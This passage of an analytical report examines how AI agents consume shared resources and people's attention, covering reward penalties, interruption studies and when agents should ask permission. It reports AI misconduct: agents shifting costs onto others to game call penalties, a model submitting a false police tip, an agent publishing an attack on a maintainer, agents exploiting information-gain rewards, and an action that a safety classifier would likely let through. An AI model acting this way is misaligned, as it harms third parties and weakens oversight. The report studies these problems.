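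Strong penalties can cause the opposite of the problem in BAGEN by training agents to give up too soon. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with OTC-PO, its calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 training steps. OTC-PO's target is the shortest correct attempt the model has just made, so the target can tighten as the model improves. Once every attempt makes the same number of calls, comparing attempts no longer provides information about how useful a call is. *LightSearcher* (2025) also uses the model's own past minimum as its standard. CARE-PO seems to have prevented the collapse in calls by setting fixed budgets, penalizing missing evidence and including a known successful attempt in each comparison, although the researchers tested it only on question answering.

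An agent can also save its user's resources by using more of somebody else's. On the eight researchers' cluster, this could happen in several ways:

- Submitting several hundred trials with one script counts as a single tool call, so an agent with a call penalty can take all 64 GPUs for the price of listing a folder.
- If the reward charges for GPU time but not storage, keeping all 600 checkpoints is a cheap precaution against having to repeat a run, and the shared disk fills up.
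- If finding a dataset takes 15 calls and asking the administrator takes one, the message saves 14 × 0.0033, or about 0.046. The agent gains as much as it would from 4.6 percentage points of success, and the administrator loses ten minutes.

Asking is often right, and training agents to ask well is a separate problem. The trouble here is that the agent would ask because it faces no penalty for using the administrator's time.

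The obvious correction is to charge for everything:

reward = success − λ₁ × calls − λ₂ × GPU-hours − λ₃ × storage − λ₄ × minutes of other people's time

Constrained training could adjust each penalty weight λ until the agent meets the corresponding target. But developers would need training environments that simulate a disk, a queue and colleagues with work to do, and the penalties would have to rise and fall with demand.

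### Whether thrift carries over to resources nobody priced

Penalizing the use of every resource during training would be less important if an agent that learned to save one resource became careful with all of them. None of the training studies tested this on a shared resource, but some of their results are relevant.

*ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims with visual tools. Adding a reward for fewer tool calls cut them from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and halved response length, from about 2,760 tokens to 1,362, while accuracy rose. Calls and tokens also fell together in CARE-PO. These results are encouraging, but a shorter investigation naturally uses fewer calls and tokens. Shared disk space is different because an agent can save calls or GPU time by using more of it.

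Savings in a single resource carry over to new tasks. Models trained with LACONIC on mathematics used 44% fewer tokens on general-knowledge and multilingual tests, with little change in accuracy. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, models trained to keep to a budget of steps also did so better on an unfamiliar benchmark. But that study trained a separate model for each kind of resource, so it doesn't show whether a model that limits its steps also limits its tokens. In BAGEN, the ability to estimate resource use transferred poorly between environments, which is another reason for doubt, although estimating use is different from reducing it.

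A direct test would be to train one group of agents with a penalty for each tool call and another on success alone, then give both the weekend task on a simulated cluster. If the first group also used fewer GPUs, deleted more old checkpoints and sent fewer messages than the second, it would have learned a general habit of economizing. If it made fewer calls but used more disk space and more of the administrator's time, training would have shifted the burden onto other people. Also penalizing storage use for half of the first group would show whether a penalty on a second resource makes agents more careful with a third.

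Even a general habit of thrift would be an imperfect substitute for respecting an unstated limit. A thrifty agent might use 20 GPUs where a wasteful one would use 64. Twenty is needlessly few on a quiet weekend, but still too many on a busy one when the other seven users expect everyone to stay near 8.

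## People's attention as a shared resource

An agent that uses few GPUs can still take up a lot of someone's time. Every agent on the eight researchers' cluster can write to the same administrator, who also has to keep the machines running.

Herbert Simon argued in "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist (2015) reprints long passages of the essay, including Simon's point that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Simon suggested that newspaper readers count their reading time as part of what a paper costs them. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes his example of a foreign office that replaced its slow teletypes with much faster printers, apparently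 without anyone asking whether the officials could read all the output.

Agents have a similar effect on messages, because they make writing almost effortless while reading takes as long as before. Reading is only part of the work. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel as Simon, said that attention includes interpreting what you notice, deciding on a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. A question that takes ten seconds to read can easily take fifteen minutes to deal with.

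### Where attention differs from compute

Attention, like compute, is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. An administrator can't easily stop colleagues, or their agents, from sending messages. As the administrator's day fills up, delays climb steeply, as they do on a busy cluster.

Nobody can measure attention exactly. A scheduler records GPU time to the second, but a mail server records only that a message arrived, not whether the recipient deleted it at once or spent the morning on it.

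People's attention also gets worse with use and recovers with rest. A GPU works as well in its four-thousandth hour as in its first, but a person may answer the fiftieth question of the day much worse than the fifth. Using less attention can therefore improve its quality as well as leave more for others.

The most important difference is that attention belongs to a person. The eight researchers may divide their GPUs however they like, but they can't decide on the administrator's behalf that their agents may write to the administrator at midnight. An unstated limit on compute depends on what most of the people sharing it would endorse. For attention, the person giving it should have much more say than the people who want to use it, even when they outnumber that person eight to one.

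### What an interruption takes

A person who attends to a message loses time and concentration. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, measured the lost time in ordinary office work. They logged 2,267 hours of activity on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. They counted an alert as the cause of a switch to an e-mail or chat program if the switch came within 15 seconds of the alert.

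People responded that quickly to 41% of e-mail alerts and 71% of chat alerts. After an e-mail alert, they took about nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left, and roughly another 16 minutes to get back to where they had been in their work. For chat alerts, these times were 8 minutes and about 11 minutes.

These averages overstate the time lost. People often dealt with other messages while they were away, and some of that was work they would have had to do anyway. A few very long absences also raised the averages. Still, the employees seemed largely unaware of how long their diversions lasted, so people who are asked how much time they lose to an interruption may underestimate it.

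A laboratory experiment found a different kind of drawback to interruptions. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German students, play a personnel manager answering a full inbox. Each person answered one batch of 12 e-mails undisturbed. In two other batches, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes with a question, either about personnel or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The times below exclude the interruptions, and the ratings run from 1 to 20.

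| | Undisturbed | Questions on the same topic | Questions on another topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer 12 e-mails | 22.8 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 20.6 minutes |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

In an experiment by Mark and colleagues, people worked faster when a supervisor kept interrupting them, and made no more errors. They also wrote slightly shorter replies and found the work more stressful and frustrating. The researchers think people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. Each batch of work lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether anyone could keep up that pace for a week.

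The interruptions would have seemed harmless to anyone who looked only at output. An agent could make the same mistake by checking only whether the administrator still answers promptly. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that a question is a small burden if it concerns what the person is already doing, since questions on the same topic caused about as much stress as unrelated questions about hot dogs.

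People don't simply want fewer messages, though. In a later study, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to turn off their e-mail notifications. Some then checked their mail less, but others checked it more, and participants said they valued knowing what had come in. An administrator would probably rather hear on Friday that the disk is filling up than find out on Monday.

### Forty messages a day

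Suppose each of the eight researchers has an agent that sends the administrator five messages a day, and each message takes 15 minutes to handle, including the time to get back to other work. That is 8 × 5 × 15 = 600 minutes, or ten hours of work a day for one person.

Each agent's log would look reasonable, because five questions in a working day is a moderate number for someone new to a cluster. The questions are excessive only when added together, and no single agent sees the total.

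The load slows everyone down long before it reaches ten hours. An administrator who did nothing but answer messages for eight hours a day could answer 32. If 24 arrive at random, the administrator is busy 75% of the time, and the simple queueing formula *S*/(1 − ρ), where *S* is the time needed per message and ρ is the fraction of time the administrator is busy, gives an average of one hour from question to answer. With 30 messages, the average is four hours. With 40, eight messages are left over each day, and after a working week the backlog is ten hours of work.

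An administrator might have two hours a day for questions, enough for eight messages, or one from each agent. This limit is unstated, like the one on GPUs, but it is harder to discover because no queue display shows how many messages are waiting or how tired the administrator is.

### When the agent asks its own user

An agent usually takes up more of its user's attention than anyone else's. Many programming agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

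Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Most commands are probably safe, and a careful reader would approve them, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. Plans may also contain more to disagree with.

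Anthropic paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers did coding tasks with Claude Code. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing these prompts with its own automated check. Still, such a low refusal rate suggests that prompts offer much less protection than their designers might assume.

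It also makes prompts an inefficient use of people's attention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends ten seconds on each prompt, the user reads prompts for about 2.8 hours per dangerous command. At a detection rate of 13.6%, that is about 20 hours for each one caught.

Many users respond by turning the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks disabled. An agent that asks too often can therefore lose the chance to ask about the few things that matter.

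Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, uses a classifier to decide which actions can go ahead. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Inside the company, it stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. This protected a shared resource without anyone having to read a stream of prompts. But the classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Submitting several hundred ordinary trials to a shared cluster is none of these, so the classifier would probably allow the weekend takeover.

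One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding because he doesn't want to keep clicking "approve", but he returns to checking each item himself when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. This seems sensible, because he is the first to lose time to a mistake in his own code, whereas a careless review wastes a colleague's time.

### People who send more with AI

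Third parties have less protection than users because they can't change an agent's settings. Much of the extra demand on their attention comes from people deliberately using AI to produce more, rather than from agents' mistakes in judgment.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at a software company whose technology chief asked developers to use AI to double their output. The company's developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

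| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment doubled. One would expect this if people's careful attention is close to fixed and they meet extra demand by spreading the rest of their attention more thinly.

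The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did bug fixes following AI-written changes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss problems that develop slowly, such as code that nobody understands. The number of merged pull requests, which the company used to judge its success, didn't show the change in reviewing.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026) reports that AI has increased the burden of code review, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The study is based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, along with a wider survey.

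Unlike company reviewers, who are paid for this work, many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and anyone can write to them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, described the burden on its security team in a July 2025 post, "Death by a thousand slops". The project was receiving about two security reports a week. About a fifth were what Stenberg called AI slop, and only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, so two a week took 3 to 24 hours of their combined time.

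Researchers are also sending more papers to arXiv, a free server where they post work before peer review. Its staff report 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit on how many papers one person could write, and moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it.

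The effort of writing a paper used to limit how many people submitted, so nobody had to write a limit down. The same was probably true of messages to administrators and bug reports to volunteers. Better judgement in the agent would help only a little. It could tell its user that a report looks weak or a paper is thin, but if the user wants to send it anyway, the responsibility is the user's.

### Agents that write to strangers on their own

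Sometimes the agent itself decides to take up a stranger's time. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, writes that the model filled in the form to say it might have information about the case. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

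Nobody had asked for a tip, so this differs from a person using AI to send more. The task set-up is partly to blame, because filling in the form is an obvious example task for a page that contains one. But the model evidently did not consider the people who read such forms. The tip gained the model no resources or influence, so a missed norm explains the case better than power-seeking.

The police marked the tip as spam, and one false message takes little time to read. The wider harm is that detectives can't safely ignore a tip line, so every false tip takes attention from real ones. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevents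 a repeat there but doesn't teach the model when to leave a form alone.

It isn't always possible to tell whether an agent or a person decided to do something that takes up someone else's time. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. In "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me", Shambaugh treats the post as the agent's own doing, but he didn't know who was running the agent and couldn't rule out a person's involvement. He lost the same amount of time either way, but whether to retrain a model or hold a person responsible to prevent another case depends on who made the decision.

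### Manners an agent would have to learn

People who work together follow many unwritten rules about one another's time, and an agent would need at least a few of them.

An agent should search for longer than a person would before it asks someone a question. A person who spends an hour looking for something a colleague could explain in a minute has arguably wasted time, but an agent can read the cluster's documentation and old messages in seconds. The agent should still ask when a search would take many GPU-hours or end in a guess about whose files are safe to delete, because either could do more harm than a question.

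Agents can take up less of a person's time by grouping their questions. Suppose each message takes the administrator 15 minutes, 5 to answer it and 10 to get back to earlier work. Answering all forty separately takes 600 minutes, but answering them in two sittings takes 40 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 220 minutes. The eight agents would have to combine their questions to achieve this, because if each grouped only its own five, the administrator would still be interrupted eight times and spend 280 minutes. Grouping is wrong for urgent messages, because an agent that saves its warning about the disk for the evening summary may send it after the disk is full.

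**An agent should have a good reason before it writes to strangers.** A colleague who answers a question today can expect help in return, but a stranger usually gets nothing back. An organisation that publishes a form or an address doesn't necessarily welcome every use of it, just as access to 64 GPUs isn't permission to use them all. A security researcher's agent that finds a serious fault in curl has a good reason to write, but if it only suspects a fault, it should test it first.

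Norms about people's attention are harder to infer from records than a limit on GPUs. Old messages show which questions people asked, but rarely the ones they answered for themselves. Strangers who receive an unwanted message usually delete it or mark it as spam instead of complaining, so the agent learns nothing. This is a serious problem because models in NormGym learned mainly from being punished for their own mistakes.

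### Caps, fees and disclosure

Organisations that can't rely on senders to limit themselves have tried to limit what reaches their staff. On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice should be.

telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so large collaborations can take turns. Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle. The cap ties the pace at which science enters the record to the time volunteers have, even though researchers working with AI can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. Avasthi is right that moderators' time is a poor measure of how much good science there is. But an uncapped flow would still have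 to pass the same moderators, and careful authors would wait longer behind careless ones.

A fee would shift to senders some of the burden that Simon noticed falls on recipients. Stenberg considered charging people to report vulnerabilities in curl, with a refund if the report proved sound, but thought this would be a hostile step for an open project and a nuisance to administer. A fee would also put off honest people with little money, while someone running an agent for profit might just pay it. The project instead stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities at the end of January 2026, which removed one reason to send weak reports but also a reward for good ones.

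Curl also asks people who report a vulnerability whether they used AI. Their answer helps a reader decide how carefully to check the report, but the people with the most reason to hide their AI use may lie about it, and disclosure doesn't shorten the report.

Penalties target carelessness more directly. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, that they submitted unchecked output from a language model. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, holds authors responsible for whatever their tools produce. Authors usually are to blame for such errors. However, a critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubts that enforcement can keep up with the volume. Finding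 the false references also takes up the attention that the rule is meant to save.

AI can do some of the reading instead, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. In the survey for *Level Up!*, though, developers who had adopted AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up, and some worried about relying on it too much. The most overloaded teams may have adopted it first, which would hide a benefit. Automated reviewers also create more to read. At the company, bots wrote about half of the comments on pull requests.

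By Simon's test, a new part of an organisation reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An assistant that answers 30 of the administrator's 40 daily questions and passes on the other 10 leaves the administrator two and a half hours of work. One that forwards all 40 with a summary attached to each gives the administrator 40 summaries to read on top of the questions.

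## When an agent should ask

An agent that can't tell whether others would accept its use of a shared resource can ask somebody, but asking takes some of that person's attention.

An agent can ask a clarifying question, request permission or give notice. It asks a clarifying question, such as "does 'best' mean most accurate or fastest?", to learn what someone wants or knows. When it requests permission, as in "may I use 32 GPUs until Sunday noon?", a yes from someone with the authority to give it can make the use acceptable. A notice, such as "I'm using 32 GPUs until Sunday noon and will release them if you need them", needs no answer. It takes less of people's time than a question or request, but it protects only those who read it soon enough to object.

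### A rule for asking

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), gave a rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. It guided LookOut, a program that read a person's incoming e-mail and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the person wanted to schedule something. The expected value of acting was then

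*p* × (value of acting if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if unwanted)

LookOut calculated the value of acting, asking and doing nothing in the same way, and chose the option with the highest value. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, so there were two thresholds for how likely the user was to want the action. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

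On the cluster, suppose the agent is considering 32 GPUs for the weekend. If that is acceptable, it saves the user 10 hours. If it isn't, colleagues lose 40 hours to delays, and the user gains nothing because the administrator cancels the jobs. Taking a small share gains nothing and harms nobody. Let *p* be the probability that 32 is acceptable and *q* the hours that a question costs. If the agent asks, it takes the 32 GPUs only after a yes. The expected values in hours are:

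- Take a small share: 0
- Take 32 GPUs: 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*)
- Ask first: 10*p* − *q*

Asking beats the small share when *p* is above *q*/10, and beats taking the GPUs when *p* is below 1 − *q*/40.

| A question costs | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| A quarter of an hour | 2.5% and 99.4% |
| Two hours | 20% and 95% |
| Eight hours or more | Never |

If asking takes only 15 minutes, the agent hardly needs to estimate *p*, because almost any doubt is enough reason to ask. If it can't ask, it should take the 32 GPUs only when *p* is above 80%.

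Horvitz counted only the value to the user, which made sense for a personal calendar, but the rule protects third parties only if the agent also counts their losses. On the cluster, an agent that left out its colleagues' 40 hours would never rate taking 32 GPUs as worse than taking a small share, so it would have no reason to ask.

An agent can also reduce its need to ask by changing its plan. If it runs short trials and pauses its queue whenever a colleague submits a job, colleagues might lose 1 hour instead of 40 when it guesses wrong. Acting is then better than asking even a 15-minute question once *p* passes 75%, and the agent would only need to send a notice.

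### How often agents ask, and whether it helps

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports from Anthropic's data that Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted in 7.1%. A turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user. New users interrupted about 5% of all turns and experienced users about 9%.

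In a separate sample of completed turns, Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval in 11%. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists involves anyone other than the user. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so these rates don't show how useful the questions were.

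*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares how seven models ask questions while shopping for simulated customers. Each of the 662 tasks has about ten requirements. On average, six are in the customer's request, two are in a stored profile, and the customer reveals the other two only if the model asks the right question. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Questions per task | First question, as share of run | Searches | Ask-only requirements met | Right product |
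|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 16.8 | 68.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 6% | 7.1 | 70.9% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 51% | 14.6 | 64.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 18% | 7.6 | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 27% | 4.6 | 60.2% | 31.6% |

GPT-5.4 asked about twelve times as many questions as Opus 4.6 but met only slightly more of the requirements that customers revealed when asked. An agent can meet such a requirement without asking if the product it picks happens to fit. Opus's longer searches had a drawback too, since it finished only 84.6% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 finished 99.4%. The table shows that asking early and often doesn't guarantee a good result, but it can't show that GPT-5.4 would do better with fewer questions, because the models differ in many other ways.

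Questions matter more when the agent can't succeed without them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) put three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could fill these gaps only by asking a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at a specific gap. Given all the information at the start, four leading models of early 2026 solved 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 1% to 39%.

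To penalise both silence and pestering, Trinh and colleagues score questions by combining precision, the share of questions that hit a gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves. The score, called Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. Agents asked much better questions when they looked around first. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

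Models have improved a lot since then. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. These scores seem to be the percentage of tasks solved, so they don't show how many questions the newer models needed. Every task also contains gaps, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent leaves people alone when it has no reason to ask.

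Instructions can make agents ask more questions, but the effect on their success rate varies. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran the same kind of task in commercial products, which rarely used their built-in tools for asking. Telling OpenAI's Codex that it would fail unless it asked raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7 and its success rate from 7% to 53%. The best instructions for Claude Code raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code did better when it was banned from inferring answers from the existing code. The code in HiL-Bench never contains the answer, but on a real cluster the same ban would lead agents to ask the administrator questions that the documentation already answers.

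In another study, asking more questions made almost no difference to agents' success. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, had agents book restaurants, hotels and trains for simulated customers, and blanked out about 40% of the sentences in the customers' replies. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a blanked-out reply. Success rose by 1.9 percentage points for an untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one. The agents were poor at recognising what they lacked, and marked as missing about half of the details they had already received. A single request at the right point recovered far more than asking every time something was blanked out.

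### Training with simulated users

Training an agent to ask takes many thousands of practice conversations, so developers usually have a second language model play the user. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, do this as follows:

1. A language model rewrites a precise task as a vague one. The simulated user keeps the precise version.
2. The agent works on the vague task and can send questions to the simulated user.
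3. The simulated user rates each question by the effort it takes. Effort is low if the precise version contains the answer, medium if the user has to reply "I don't know", and high if answering would mean doing extra work, such as reading code.
4. The agent earns a reward for success, plus 0.05 if all its questions were low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. A further reward depends on following the user's preferences, such as asking only at the start.
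5. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on the total of these rewards.

If success is worth 1 point, a high-effort question halves the reward for succeeding, so the agent gains from asking only if the question more than doubles its chance of success. But the training treats totals below zero as zero, so needless questions don't lower the agent's reward in a run that fails completely.

The table shows results for Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on finding which parts of a program need changing.

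| Training | Task score | Sessions with low effort for the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% |

The trained agent asked questions in 100% of vague tasks, up from 50%, and still rarely asked when the instructions were precise. Without the reward for easy questions, it asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or had to work to answer.

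Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience try the agent. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people judged the number about right in 79%. But it solved barely more problems than the untrained model (71% versus 70%). Some participants complained that it asked excessive or generic questions, or got stuck in a loop when they didn't have the details it requested. It also asked more high-effort questions than the untrained model, partly because the simulated users didn't accurately reflect what real people find burdensome.

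Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward on HiL-Bench. Their 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 for each question that hit a gap, lost 0.1 for each that didn't, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and task success all improved, and training on database tasks also improved questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. The sizes of these rewards determine how willing the agent is to bother people. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap exceeds 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. The agent can therefore gain by asking even when more than four in five of its questions will be useless. Raising the penalty to 0.5 would raise the threshold to about 48%.

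### Rewarding information and assigning credit

Another approach is to reward a question for what the agent learns from it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) starts with supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations in which clarifying questions resolve an ambiguity. It then uses reinforcement learning, where the agent can ask up to three questions per attempt and receives a reward for its final answer plus a reward for the information each question gains.

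An agent can exploit this kind of reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that training against a cooperative simulated user taught the agent to repeat vague, catch-all questions, because these drew out plenty of information. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. A real administrator who was asked "is there anything I should know?" before every job would probably also become less willing to answer. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a language model to judge the quality of the questions, and reports higher task success with shorter conversations.

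Rewards that depend only on how a conversation ends have a different weakness. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and training strengthens every step of the attempts that scored above average. As Bao and colleagues point out, a turn that asks for a missing date then gets the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search. Their remedy, STAGPO, works in three steps:

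1. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap.
2. The training program finds turns from different attempts at the same task where these notes describe the same situation.
3. It compares how those attempts ended. A turn gets extra credit if its attempt did better than the average for that situation, and loses credit if it did worse.

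Each later turn reduces the final reward by 5%, so quick solutions count for more. For example, three attempts might reach the same situation. One asks for the date and succeeds four turns later, so its result counts as 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. The other two guess and fail, so the average is 0.27. Subtracting that average gives the question a score of 0.54 and each guess −0.27, before rescaling. With 40% of sentences blanked out, STAGPO raised booking success from 72.0% to 76.8% for a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Unlike the models they were compared with, the STAGPO models first had a short round of supervised fine-tuning, so the method itself may not account for the whole gain.

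In all of these studies, the person who answers the agent's questions is the one who wants the task done, and nobody else is asking that person questions at the same time. An agent trained this way might learn to ask its user good questions without learning when to disturb an administrator who gains nothing from the task.

### Whom to ask

The researcher can say what she means by "best" and how much another point of accuracy is worth to her. She may also know how many GPUs her group will tolerate her using, or already have everyone's agreement to use them over the weekend. But she can't give the agent permission to use her colleagues' share, and she benefits if her answer is generous.

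Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that using 32 GPUs is acceptable. If the researcher always says yes when it is acceptable, and also says yes 30% of the time when it isn't, her yes raises the probability to 0.5/0.65, or 77%, which is below the 80% the agent needs to go ahead without asking anyone else. A tired person's automatic approval is also weak evidence, because they would probably have said yes even if the request weren't acceptable.

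An agent should ask permission from the people who would bear the loss, or from someone they have authorised to decide. For the GPUs, that means the seven colleagues, or the administrator if the group has delegated such decisions. Before deleting a file, the agent should ask its owner. At two minutes each, one message in a shared channel takes seven people about 14 minutes in total, roughly as long as an administrator might need to deal with the question alone. The message also reaches the colleague whose Sunday deadline the administrator may not know about.

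An agent should make its request easy to answer by stating how much it wants, for how long, and what it will do if nobody replies. For example, it could write, "May I use 32 GPUs until Sunday noon? I'll stay on 8 unless someone agrees."

### When nobody answers

At 6 p.m. on Friday, the researcher has gone home and her colleagues may have stopped reading messages. Horvitz designed LookOut to handle silence politely. It waited for a while, longer if it estimated that the person probably wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and withdrew.

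An agent on the cluster can start immediately on a small share and run the most informative trials first, so that it wastes little time waiting for approval. It can also have the larger batch ready to start as soon as somebody agrees. This follows another of Horvitz's principles, to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when unsure. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the person choose.

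The calculation sometimes favours going ahead without an answer. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that using 32 GPUs is acceptable, taking them gains 10 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = 5 hours on average. But the agent's estimate may be wrong. If the true chance is 75%, the same decision loses 2.5 hours on average, and the loss falls on colleagues who never agreed to the risk. An agent should therefore require a larger expected gain before acting without consent, unless it can quickly reverse what it does.

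Waiting for a reply can also do harm. If the agent's own checkpoints are filling the disk and nobody replies, it should stop writing and delete the copies it knows it doesn't need, since it doesn't need permission to use less. It should leave other people's files alone, however full the disk gets.

### Moving the overuse from machines to people

An agent that asks about everything may avoid overusing the GPUs only by taking up too much of the administrator's attention. This is a serious objection because the quarter-hour question in the example is worth asking at almost any level of doubt, so eight agents could each decide to ask it several times a day. The two studies by Qu and colleagues also showed that products that ask more don't reliably stay in scope.

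The error lies in treating the cost of a question as fixed. In the simple queueing model, one more message adds *S*/(1 − ρ)² of waiting in total, where *S* is again the time per message and ρ the administrator's load. Take 15 minutes per message and an eight-hour day:

| Messages a day | Waiting added by one more |
|---|---|
| 8 | 27 minutes |
| 21 | A little over 2 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours |

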